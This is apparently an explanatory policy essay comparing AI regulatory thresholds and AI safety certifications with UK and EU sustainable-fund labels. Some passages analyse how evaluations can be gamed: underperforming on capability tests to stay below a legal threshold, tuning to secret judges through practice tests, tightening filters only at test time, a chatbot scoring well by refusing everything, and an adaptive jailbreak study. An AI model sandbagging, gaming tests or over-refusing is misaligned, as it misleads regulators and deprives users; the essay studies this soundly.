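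Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Four days earlier, the former White House adviser David Sacks had estimated that leading models were trained with about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks and Kaplan could both be right, since other companies may well use that much. But if informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of ten, they can't check whether a developer has reported its compute honestly.

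backslashN worries most about proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since trailing developers might soon build dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two views are compatible, because a company needs a great deal of computing for the experiments that lead to better methods, even if each final training run is modest.

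### Who can change the number

The Commission has the strongest power to keep its threshold current. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as improvements in algorithms or hardware. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, benchmarks should supplement the threshold.

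In California, only the legislature can change the definition. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators struck that power to address opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Legislators also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If efficiency triples every year, training the same model will by then take only about a third of the compute it takes now.

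New York's financial regulator can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, a broader power than any California agency has. But the statute itself sets the training-compute threshold of 10^26, which a regulator normally can't override. From 2028, the regulator may recommend changes to legislators in its yearly report.

The Commerce Department took more than a year to rewrite its chip limits, even though it could do so on its own and Nvidia had publicly announced what it was doing. Lawmakers in California and New York have a slower process and much less information about the products.

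### The case for counting compute

The main argument for compute thresholds is that developers can tell before training whether they will cross one. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points to recitals that expect developers to know this because training takes considerable planning. A capability test can't give that warning, since there is no model to test yet. SB 53 asks the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but poorly on the third, as Kaplan's remark about public estimates shows. An auditor with access to a company's chip records could estimate compute far better than the public can.

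It is also fairly hard for a developer to reduce its compute count by a large amount without ending up with a much weaker model. The developer in the example can go from 1.04 to 0.97 × 10^25 by stopping two days early, but to get from 5 × 10^25 to below 10^25 it would need better methods, another model to imitate or a dishonest count. The threshold also spares most universities and small companies at almost no cost to the regulator. Because it does not measure danger, it will misclassify some models. Those mistakes are tolerable if the law uses the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and if someone can also bring in a dangerous model that falls below it. The EU's designation power allows this, but the American laws have no equivalent.

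### Company tests and capability scores

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The research-spending test would close a gap in the state laws. California, for example, does not count a start-up that sells nothing as a large developer, even if it has raised several billion dollars and trains the world's most capable model.

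Companies have some of the same freedom in defining "AI-related revenue" that fund managers had in defining "sustainable investment". A software company with $2 billion in sales could attribute 20% of them to its AI features, report $400 million and stay below the threshold, unless its research spending brought it under the law anyway. California's test uses total revenue, which is much harder to redefine.

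Sacks objected that a 10^25 cutoff was about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models and could raise costs for smaller developers, which would favor better-funded laboratories. A company test would address much of this objection by exempting most small developers. His point about Anthropic's interest is stronger, since Anthropic already does much of what the rules would require and its competitors would bear more of the new cost.

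Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things inside AI companies: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. It gives figures for Anthropic and says that independent evaluators will check them. A regulator could use such measures to follow a company whose individual models all stay below a compute threshold, but none of them sets a point at which a legal duty begins.

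Capability scores are closer than training compute to what legislators care about, and Article 51 already allows the Commission to use benchmarks. They have the weaknesses of other AI tests, but here a developer that wants to stay out of scope benefits from a low score. Suppose a law covers models that score at least 70 on a test, and a model's results vary around a true score of 72 with a standard deviation of 2. A single run falls below 70 about 16% of the time. If the developer can run the test five times and report the lowest result, the chance rises to 58%. A developer could also make little effort to bring out the model's best performance.

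Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main training run and before reinforcement learning, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better methods as well as larger budgets, so a developer could not avoid the limit by training more efficiently. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss also does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could keep its loss above the limit and continue to make its models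 more capable.

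## The 70% labels in the UK and the revised EU rules

Fund regulators in the UK and the EU have both settled on a 70% threshold, while lawmakers still disagree about what an AI threshold should count. A UK fund with an official sustainability label must hold at least 70% of its assets in line with its sustainability objective. In November 2026, the EU institutions agreed to replace Articles 8 and 9 with three categories, each with a 70% minimum. The main difference is that the UK regulator reviews a fund's documents and a sample portfolio before the fund uses the label.

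### Four labels and a check before use

UK managers have been able to use the labels since July 2024, and their use is voluntary. "Sustainability Focus" is for funds whose assets already meet a credible standard of sustainability. "Sustainability Improvers" is for funds whose assets have the potential to meet such a standard over time. "Sustainability Impact" is for funds that aim for a measurable positive effect on an environmental or social problem. Funds that combine these approaches can use "Sustainability Mixed Goals".

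As under SFDR, the manager of a fund with a UK label uses its own definition of sustainable, writing the fund's sustainability objective and choosing the standard for judging each holding. Before using the label, though, the manager must show that the standard rests on evidence and have it assessed by someone independent of the fund's investment team. At least 70% of the assets must serve the objective, and the rest must not conflict with it.

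A manager who finds this too demanding can leave the fund unlabelled and still describe its sustainability features, provided that the fund follows separate naming and marketing rules. The fund's name may not include "sustainable" or "impact", and the manager must tell investors that the fund has no label.

The FCA asks for a model portfolio when it reviews a fund's documents, so that it can check whether the description matches what the fund will hold. *Sustainability Disclosure Requirements labels* (FCA, 2026) describes this step and gives examples of good and poor practice. A model portfolio shows only what the manager intends to hold, so the check could catch a fund that was never going to reach 70%, but not one that reaches it at launch and falls below it a year later. METR's test of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 had the same limit, because Anthropic could keep changing the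 model afterwards.

### About 130 labelled funds instead of 280

The FCA had expected managers to label about 45% of some 630 funds, or roughly 280. Published counts since mid-2025 range from 104 to just over 130. Growth probably explains part of the spread, since the FCA reported in February 2026 that the number of labels had increased. The counts may also differ in scope, because funds without FCA authorisation can use the labels and a count could leave them out. The highest count is the fairest to compare with the forecast, and it is 21% of the 630 funds, less than half the share the FCA expected.

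In the EU, where managers classified their own funds, Article 8 funds alone held 52% of fund assets by January 2023. The comparison with the UK is rough, because the UK figure is based on the number of funds and the EU figure on assets. The UK labels are also more demanding, and they arrived after the popularity of sustainable investing had peaked. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that having to defend a label in advance discourages many managers who would willingly have classified their funds themselves.

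Low uptake could mean that the review kept out funds that did not deserve a label, or that it deterred managers of good funds who did not want months of correspondence with a regulator. The number of labelled funds is consistent with either explanation, but a researcher could test them by comparing the holdings of labelled funds with those of unlabelled funds that still advertise sustainability features. If both groups held much the same companies, the label would be keeping out good funds and giving investors little information.

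Fund managers have complained that the review was more prescriptive than the FCA had promised. The FCA calls the regime "principles-based" and tells firms not to use its examples as templates, so managers have no checklist, but an official can still find their document inadequate. Managers in that position tend to copy wording that has already passed, though the FCA says a good disclosure avoids copying from its examples or from competitors. The complaint is therefore plausible. But a precise checklist would let managers comply only on paper, which is how many funds entered Article 8.

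### The asset that counted twice

Some of the FCA's findings had nothing to do with principles. In one of its examples of poor practice, a manager had counted an asset worth 10% of the fund towards the threshold twice.

A fund with the Mixed Goals label can appear to meet the 70% threshold by counting a holding twice, because its manager has to state how much of the fund follows each approach. Suppose a fund has £100, and its manager lists £45 of holdings as already sustainable and £25 as improving, for a reported total of 70%. Both lists include the same £10 holding in a train maker, because its factories meet the standard today and its supply chain is improving. Only £60 of holdings qualify, so the fund misses the threshold by 10 percentage points.

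An investor who sees only the two percentages cannot detect the mistake, but a reviewer with the full portfolio can by adding up the holdings. The 70 pounds the manager reports and the 40 pounds of other holdings come to 110 pounds, in a fund that has 100. The manager may have made an honest error, and the FCA can check for it using the list of holdings, without judging whether trains are sustainable.

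The FCA found that applications had improved as firms got used to the requirements, but it was not always clear whether or how a fund met the criteria, or whether its disclosures matched its investments. It wants managers to explain words that are open to interpretation, such as "affordable". A housing fund could reach 70% or fall well short depending on whether "affordable" means 20% below the market rent or a rent that a low-income family can pay.

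### Three categories to replace Articles 8 and 9

EU lawmakers had a different problem, since nearly everyone had already adopted their labels. Renew Europe is the political group of Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, the Parliament's lead negotiator. On the night of the deal, it argued in *Green finance reform* (2026) that the market had more use for a definition of a sustainable product than for long, incomprehensible reports.

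The EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, wrote that complexity, excessive reporting and unclear rules can create a risk of greenwashing (quoted in Alves, 2026, *Acordo europeu sobre finanças sustentáveis prevê regras mais simples e menos encargos*). The evidence supports this only in part, because the confusion also made the categories less useful to greenwashers.

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached their provisional agreement on 19 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026). Under the agreement, at least 70% of a product's investments must follow the sustainability strategy of its category, and every category excludes certain harmful industries and activities, according to *AB, finansal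 ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

The categories differ mostly in what they exclude. According to the law firm Proskauer, the fossil fuel limits in the Commission's original proposal become stricter from one category to the next.

| Category | Intended for | Fossil fuel exclusions proposed in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
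| ESG basics | Products that apply ESG criteria but do not meet the conditions of the other categories | Companies with 1% of revenue from hard coal and lignite |
| Transition | Products that invest in companies or projects with a credible path away from unsustainable activities | The same, plus developers of new coal, oil or gas projects and certain coal power companies without a phase-out plan |
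| Sustainable | Products that contribute to sustainability objectives | All of the above, plus companies with 10% of revenue from oil, 50% from gas or 50% from high-carbon electricity |

The deal also allows only products in one of the three categories to make ESG claims in their names and marketing. Under the 2021 rules, almost any public claim about sustainability put a fund into Article 8. A product that uses sustainability disclosures but does not meet the new criteria must state that it does not meet them. This requirement was Gerbrandy's idea and resembles the UK's treatment of unlabelled funds.

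Under the revised EU rules, companies will no longer report on the combined harm done by all their investments, according to Renew Europe, so the 500-employee threshold for that reporting loses its purpose. Client documents will shrink to two pages. Sustainable products will have to report indicators on greenhouse gas emissions and biodiversity, and transition products on fossil fuels and greenhouse gas emissions.

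The requirement that a sustainable investment do no significant harm has probably been dropped too. Eurosif (2026), an association for sustainable finance, complained in September that neither the Council nor the Parliament's economic committee had kept it in the sustainable category. Managers had always interpreted that test for themselves, so a fixed list of exclusions may restrain them more. But a list covers only the harms that lawmakers anticipated. A company that pollutes a river while making parts for wind turbines could stay within every limit in the table.

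The weakest category, ESG basics, may also end up looser than today's rules on fund names. A fund with "ESG" in its name currently has to meet ESMA's 80% threshold and may not hold a company that earns 10% of its revenue from oil. Under the Commission's version of ESG basics, it would need only 70% and could hold that company.

Fund managers have asked for the new law to replace ESMA's guidelines, to avoid following two overlapping sets of naming rules, according to Mondaq's *SFDR 2.0 in focus*. If lawmakers agree and retain the coal limit as the only fossil fuel exclusion, a manager who changed "ESG" to "Screened" in a fund's name in 2025 to avoid selling its oil shares could restore the old name and keep the shares.

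The new names should also mean more to investors than article numbers did, so managers will have more to gain from applying them too loosely. Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, said the reform would make products "more trustworthy and easier to design and sell" (Sustainability Online, *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products*, 2026). Those aims can conflict, and negotiators spent much of the year between the proposal and the deal deciding how easy the 70% threshold should be to meet.

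### How the 70% was negotiated

The Council set out its position on 24 June 2026. Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainable Finance* (2026) lists the main changes. The Council kept the 70% threshold, but several of its amendments changed what a manager has to do to reach it.

| Issue | Council's position, June 2026 | Reported outcome, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 70% | Three years at most | No limit reported |
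| Public-sector bonds | Count for up to 15 percentage points | Allowed in the transition category on conditions, no cap reported |
| Companies expanding fossil fuels | Allowed in the transition category if 20% of capital spending is green | Same 20%, which must rise, plus a dated emissions strategy |
| Funds sold only to professionals | May opt out | Categories are voluntary |
| Start of the new rules | 24 months, instead of the Commission's 18 | Two years after publication |

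Most of these points remain in some form. Anadolu Ajansı does not mention the phase-in or the 15-point cap, so it is unclear whether they remain, and either would change what the threshold means.

A phase-in matters most to private funds, which get commitments from investors and invest the money over several years. If a fund has raised 100 million euros and invested 40 million, 36 million of it in qualifying projects, those projects make up 36% of its total assets but 90% of the money it has invested.

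The industry wanted managers to be allowed to use the second measure where it fits their strategy, and to have flexibility while a fund is growing or winding down. That is reasonable for a fund building wind farms. The Council's three-year limit would stop a manager from describing a fund as still growing for most of its life, but it would also let a fund use the category for up to three years with far less than 70% in qualifying assets.

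Government bonds are harder to classify, because a state that borrows for general purposes spends the money on pensions, motorways and solar panels alike, and investors cannot tell which of these a particular bond paid for. Managers of mixed funds hold many such bonds and asked for them to count in both the transition and the sustainable categories. The Council's cap would let them count for at most 15% of a fund. A fund with 55% in transition companies and 15% in government bonds would then reach the 70% threshold, while one with 45% in companies and 25% in bonds would reach only 60%. The cap would therefore lower the real minimum for transition companies from 70% to 55%. Without a cap, a fund made up almost entirely of government bonds could qualify, unless the conditions prevent it.

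### Oil companies in transition funds

The Commission had wanted to bar transition funds from investing in companies that develop new fossil fuel projects. Travers Smith's *SFDR 2.0 finalised proposals* (2025) describes a ban covering exploration, extraction, distribution and refining. The Council replaced it with a test of how a company spends its money, and the Parliament's committee followed in September with a stricter version of that test.

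According to Eurosif, the committee's version would let a company that plans to expand fossil fuels stay eligible if it put at least 20% of its capital spending into activities aligned with the EU's green taxonomy. The company would also need a plan to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which come from its own operations and the energy it buys. It would have to spend more on taxonomy-aligned activities than on fossil fuel expansion, and phase out any coal power.

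The comparison with fossil fuel expansion can change whether a company qualifies. Suppose an oil company spends 10 billion euros in a year, with 2 billion going to wind farms, 3 billion to new oil fields and 5 billion to maintaining existing sites. It passes a 20% test but fails the committee's additional condition, because it spends more on new oil fields than on wind farms. To pass, it would have to move just over half a billion from oil fields to wind farms, which is the kind of change the category is meant to encourage.

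According to Anadolu Ajansı, the agreed text requires 20% taxonomy-aligned spending, an increase in that share over time, and an emissions strategy with a timetable that is compatible with the Paris Agreement. The agency's report does not mention the comparison between green spending and new fossil fuel projects, so the oil company in the example may well pass.

Requiring the share to keep rising is stricter than requiring a fixed 20%, but it can favor companies that start low. A company that starts at 20% can comply with small yearly increases, while one that starts at 45% has less room to grow and could fail by slipping to 44%. A company that expects this has a reason to postpone green projects until after its first measurement, or to spread them thinly over several years. The size of these effects depends on how fast the final text makes companies raise the share and over how many years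 it averages their spending.

The 20% threshold for companies and the 70% threshold for funds also compound. In an extreme case, a transition fund could fill its 70% with companies that just pass the spending test and the other 30% with companies that have no green spending. Weighted by the size of the holdings, the companies in that fund would devote 14% of their capital spending to green activities (0.7 × 20%). If government bonds made up 15 points of the 70%, the figure would be 11%. A real fund would probably do better, but a buyer who sees "at least 70%" on a two-page document is unlikely to realise the figure could be this low.

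Eurosif's director, Aleksandra Palinska, raised a more basic objection. She argued that eligibility should depend on a company's whole strategy and a credible transition plan already under way, so that a few green projects cannot make up for continuing expansion. A company would find it harder to pass a strategy test with one well-timed purchase of a wind farm. But the test would bring back judgement about what counts as credible, which managers exploited under Articles 8 and 9. An outsider can at least calculate the result of the spending test from a company's accounts.

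### Funds for professional investors

The Council's most far-reaching change would let managers of alternative investment funds ignore the categories if they sell these funds only to professional investors. Alternative investment funds are those outside the EU's standard UCITS regime, such as private equity and property funds. Frank Bold's *Why the Council's mandate on SFDR 2.0 is a huge step backwards* points out that neither the Commission's nor the Parliament's draft included this exemption, and warns that it could remove a meaningful part of the market from the framework.

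The Parliament's committee then accepted the exemption on the condition that exempt funds not use sustainability terms in their names or marketing. The final deal makes the categories voluntary for these funds and reserves ESG claims in names and marketing for products in a category. If this restriction also covers exempt funds, the deal keeps the committee's condition, and a private equity manager who skips the categories cannot use the word "sustainable" in a fund's name or marketing.

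The case for an exemption is that professionals can look after themselves, since a pension fund, for example, can ask a manager for whatever information it wants. The law firm Linklaters responds in *EU SFDR 2.0 moves one step closer to trilogues* that individual arrangements cost money and make funds harder to compare.

The "delegated window dressing" that Parise and Rubin described in the US suggests another objection. If a pension fund would rather not look closely, it is the members who need the information, and they do not negotiate with anyone. Evidence from US share funds may not apply to European private equity, but it weakens the assumption that professional buyers always want the information.

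### From March 2021 to about 2029

EU regulators responded to problems with Articles 8 and 9 in small steps for almost five years before the Commission proposed replacing them. The table shows each step and what prompted it.

| Date | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | SFDR starts to apply | Investors could not compare sustainability claims |
| July 2021 | The Commission confirms that Article 8 sets no minimum and that Article 9 funds must hold sustainable investments | Questions about what the articles covered |
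| June 2022 | The EU's financial regulators repeat the point about Article 9 | Loose readings of Article 9, with stricter disclosure due in 2023 |
| January 2023 | Detailed disclosure standards apply | A requirement of the original law |
| April 2023 | The Commission leaves the measurement of sustainable investment to managers and accepts funds that track EU climate benchmarks | Regulators' questions, while managers were taking 175 billion euros out of Article 9 |
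| September 2023 | The Commission consults on a wider reform | Use of the articles as labels |
| May 2024 | ESMA publishes its guidelines on fund names, which cover existing funds from May 2025 | The spread of ESG words in names, and signs that portfolios did not always follow |
| June 2024 | The EU's financial regulators ask for proper product categories | Marketing that treated the articles as quality labels |
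| November 2025 | The Commission proposes three categories with a 70% minimum | The consultation and an impact assessment |
| June 2026 | The Council adopts its position | Objections from governments and industry |
| September 2026 | The Parliament's economic committee sets out its position | Gaps in the Commission's proposal |
| November 2026 | The Parliament and the Council reach a provisional deal | About a month of joint negotiations |
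| Probably 2027 | Formal approval and publication | |
| Probably 2029 | The new categories apply | A two-year wait after publication |

The negotiations between the institutions began around mid-October, when Eurosif published its recommendations for them in *SFDR review* (2026). The talks were quick by EU standards, which Gerbrandy credited to an impact assessment that predated the wider political fight over cutting regulation. His majority in the Parliament stretched from the Greens to the conservative ECR group.

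The longest delay came before the Commission proposed its reform, almost three years after the Article 9 downgrades. The regulators had insisted on a strict reading of Article 9 in 2022, but the Commission's answers of April 2023 made it easier to satisfy, so managers received two contradictory readings before anyone changed the law.

Most of the evidence that prompted these steps was about how managers used the labels. Allcott and colleagues published their results on flows and portfolios only in 2026, after the Commission had made its proposal. If lawmakers had known earlier how little investors noticed the categories, they might have felt less urgency or spent more effort on how the label looks.

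The start date has slipped as well. In *SFDR 2.0 Officially Launched by European Commission*, Maleva-Otto, Verwey and colleagues (2025) expected the changes to take effect at the end of 2027 at the earliest, or in 2028. Early 2029 is now more likely, about eight years after Articles 8 and 9 began to apply, because formal votes are still to come and the rules will take effect two years after publication. A fund that opens in 2027 will classify itself under the old articles and then choose again under the new rules. Researchers who record its category and holdings at the start will be able to see whether its manager changed the category or the holdings.

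## Certificates and safety grades for AI systems

The FCA examines a fund's documents and model portfolio before the fund may use a sustainability label. No public authority does the same for a chatbot, so AI companies that want outside evidence of safety choose among private schemes. The best known are ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and AILuminate. They assess different things, so a product could do well on one and badly on another.

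| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI work | An AI agent and the controls around it | A chatbot's answers to risky prompts |
| Standard to meet | Required procedures, no safety score | Mandatory controls and technical tests | Five grades based on the rate of harmful answers |
| Examiner | Certification body | AIUC and an authorised auditor | MLCommons |
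| Repetition | Smaller audit every year | Yearly audit, tests at least quarterly | A changed system needs a new test |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the missing safety score

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that the organisation does all this. A certificate normally lasts three years.

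The standard does not specify how safe the AI has to be. MLCommons (2026) notes that the standard lacks the measurements needed to show that a model stays within acceptable limits. MLCommons has an interest in saying this because it offers a test that would fill the gap, but the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) had already made a similar point about AI management standards in general. These standards describe how organisations should make and carry out decisions, but not whether the aim is safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The report called for governments to decide the aim.

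Suppose two companies sell medical chatbots. The first allows one dangerous answer in every 10,000 and the second allows one in every 100. If both write down their limit, test against it every month and fix any breach, both could earn the certificate, much as two managers with very different definitions of "sustainable investment" could both run Article 9 funds.

Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. It has also disclosed that its bioweapon filters were off for contractors for eleven months. Both can be true because the auditor checks whether a company has procedures for finding and correcting lapses, and a company with such procedures can still find a lapse late.

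ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets competence requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). The US accreditation board, ANAB, approved its first certifier only in September 2024, says Sensiba, an audit firm that gained the same approval the following May. No certificate from an ANAB-approved certifier has yet completed its three-year cycle, so nobody knows how often auditors will refuse to renew one.

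Figures on uptake are scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 36% of survey respondents named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their work on responsible AI. That measures awareness, and a company can follow a standard without paying for certification.

### AIUC-1 and quarterly tests

AIUC-1 covers AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by answering customers or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote it. According to Fortune (2025), the start-up launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including an Anthropic cofounder. The company set out to build insurance, audits and certification for agents together.

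The standard has 51 requirements in six areas, from data privacy to effects on society, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consultancy service. It has 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, so two certified agents could differ by dozens of controls. Auditors review the company's controls once a year, and technical testing takes place at least every quarter.

According to the audit firm Schellman, the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC then looks for gaps in the agents' safeguards and helps the company close them before the audit. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and BSI also offers the audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

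Quarterly testing is AIUC-1's main advantage over a single check before launch, such as the FCA's. But agents can change many times between tests. Companies that know the test dates could also tighten an agent's filters for the test and loosen them afterwards, much as some fund managers bought greener shares before quarter-end. Nobody has shown that this happens with AIUC-1, but the scheme is too new for anyone to have looked properly.

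Announcements can make a certificate sound broader than it is. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, said its certificate, from an audit by Schellman, "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. The security writer Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, since a report on "the agent" without those details usually won't cover what the buyer uses. Buyers can use the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of certified organisations to confirm that a certificate exists.

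### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate is the only one of the three that publishes a numerical scale for harmful behaviour. MLCommons sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Some prompts make blunt requests for something harmful, and others use simple tricks, such as claiming to be from a safety researcher. A group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small sample.

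The score S is the percentage of answers that break the rules. Most grades depend on a ratio:

S* = the chatbot's score / the reference system's score

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, give the boundaries.

| Grade | Condition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S at most 0.1% | Absolute |
| Very Good | S* at most 0.5 | Relative |
| Good | S* above 0.5 and below 1.5 | Relative |
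| Fair | S* at least 1.5 and below 3 | Relative |
| Poor | S* at least 3 | Relative |

An overall grade of Excellent allows 12 bad answers in 12,000. A chatbot whose true rate of bad answers is 0.15% would have about a 9% chance of earning it, compared with 56% in the earlier example with 1,000 prompts. But MLCommons also grades each category separately, and those grades are based on 1,000 prompts each.

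The judging models make mistakes, mostly by marking harmless answers as harmful, because their designers wanted them to miss as few harmful answers as possible. Ghosh and colleagues consider the effect on the relative grades much reduced because the same error inflates the reference system's score, but it does not cancel entirely. If the judges wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless answers, a chatbot with a true rate of 0.4% scores about 0.9%, and a reference with a true rate of 1% scores about 1.5%. The ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the chatbot drops from Very Good to Good. At that error rate, a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would still score about 0.5%, which is too high for Excellent.

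MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems, with four graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. MLCommons set the top grade above what any system had achieved to give developers something to aim for.

### When the reference system improves

MLCommons bases the reference on small open models, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open licences. It takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their scores, so at least two small models always earn Good or better. As small models improve, the reference score falls and every relative grade becomes harder to get.

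The table shows what happens to four invented chatbots whose answers never change.

| Chatbot's violation rate | Reference at 2% | Reference at 1% | Reference at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | Excellent | Excellent | Excellent |
| 0.4% | Very Good | Very Good | Good |
| 0.8% | Very Good | Good | Fair |
| 1.6% | Good | Fair | Poor |

The chatbot with a rate of 0.8% drops from Very Good to Fair even though its answers have not become worse. A buyer who assumes each grade stands for a fixed level of safety would think the chatbot had become less safe.

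Judging by the published results, one new model could cause such a shift. Google's Gemma 2 9b, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, earned Very Good in English, so it gave at most half as many bad answers as the reference. If a second small open model matched it, the reference score would fall by at least half. Gemma would drop to Good, and any system that had given at least three quarters as many bad answers as the old reference would be Fair or Poor.

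Morningstar's globes are also relative, so a fund can lose its fifth globe because other funds became greener. A relative scale keeps up with the technology, but a buyer cannot tell from it whether the whole field is safe enough. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) uses absolute boundaries, with an A for 80 points or more and a B for 65 to 79. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got an A with 81 and Claude Opus 4.6 got a B with 79. Those grades would stay the same if every rival improved, but the different letters make a two-point gap look larger than it probably is.

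AILuminate's scale would also lose its second-best grade, Very Good, if small models became very safe. Once the reference falls to 0.2%, a chatbot needs 0.1% or less to be Very Good, which already makes it Excellent.

MLCommons limits confusion by tying each score to a version of the test. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to compare official results only within the same version and language. A company that quotes a grade must state the version, the language and the date it looked the grade up. Language matters because a model's grade can differ between languages. Gemma 2 9b, for example, got only Good in the French results.

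### Hidden prompts and a rehearsal

MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train a model on the answers. It drew them at random from the same pool as a separate practice set of 12,000, and has published 10% of the practice set. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official test. If a model did much worse on the reserve prompts than on the older ones, that would suggest its developer had tuned it to the older ones. New prompts come from contributors who must pass a documented qualification process, according to MLCommons (2026).

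The exact mix of judging models is also secret. A developer with a copy of it could filter out every answer the judges would mark as harmful, and its system would score perfectly without being perfectly safe. After an official test, the developer gets a grade report but no list of failed prompts.

MLCommons also bars developers from tuning a system to refuse the tested topics selectively. If a developer advertises a system's grade, that system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Breaking these rules, even by accident, can lead to a permanent ban. The rules are aimed at developers that submit a version customers never use, but MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to enforce them.

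The online practice test is the weak point. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it uses the same private judges as the official test and closely predicts the official result. Developers can see how the judges classified each practice prompt, so by practicing repeatedly they could learn which responses the judges reject without ever seeing the judges' code. MLCommons forbids publishing practice results, which stops a company from advertising its best one, but developers can still use the results to adjust the model.

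Some of that is legitimate, since a developer that finds and fixes a dangerous answer has made its product safer, but the fix may work only for prompts like those in the pool. MLCommons believes there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. That is hard to accept given that fund managers changed their portfolios for a few days to gain a globe. There is no public evidence of cheating on AILuminate, but developers have had little to gain from a better grade so far.

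A chatbot can also score well by refusing to help with anything, because the test does not measure usefulness. MLCommons acknowledges this but expects it to be rare, presumably because few people would use such a chatbot.

### What a good grade leaves out

Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so it misses harm that develops over a long conversation. The tests also leave out expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues report a side study in which the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking, and the success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse against prompts designed to get round its safeguards. MLCommons has a draft test for such attacks, but the published results do not name the models.

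All 15 systems in the English results date from 2024. MLCommons treats any change to a system, even to its instructions, as a new system, so a grade for Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not officially apply to the Claude models on sale in December 2026. MLCommons wants to cover as many models as possible and keep the results current, but developers have released models much faster than it has published grades.

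Developers can also decline to take part. MLCommons lists three systems that qualified for testing but whose makers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results: xAI's Grok-3 preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a version of Llama modified by NVIDIA. NVIDIA employs the first author of the AILuminate paper. The three systems were still on the list in a copy of the Chinese-language results from May 2026.

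The three companies' refusal to be graded is the closest AI counterpart so far to fund managers dropping "sustainable" from a fund's name. It is weak evidence of gaming, because a company may refuse for legal reasons or because it dislikes the test, and outsiders don't know what grades the three would have received. Naming them at least lets buyers ask about the refusal, much as the UK requires managers to disclose when a fund has no label.

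### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU is introducing compulsory checks for some uses of AI. Before selling a system that the AI Act classes as high-risk, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

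In most cases the provider does the check itself.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI that is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the existing product law requires, often an outside body |

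Notified bodies are outside organisations that national governments have approved. General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT are not part of this system and have separate duties, which the EU's Code of Practice describes.

A provider can also conclude that its product is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed field. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that only converts their CVs into a common format probably isn't, because it performs a narrow task and doesn't influence the decision. The provider makes the initial judgement and has to document it. Fund managers also chose between Articles 6 and 8 themselves, though an AI provider will usually want to avoid the stricter category.

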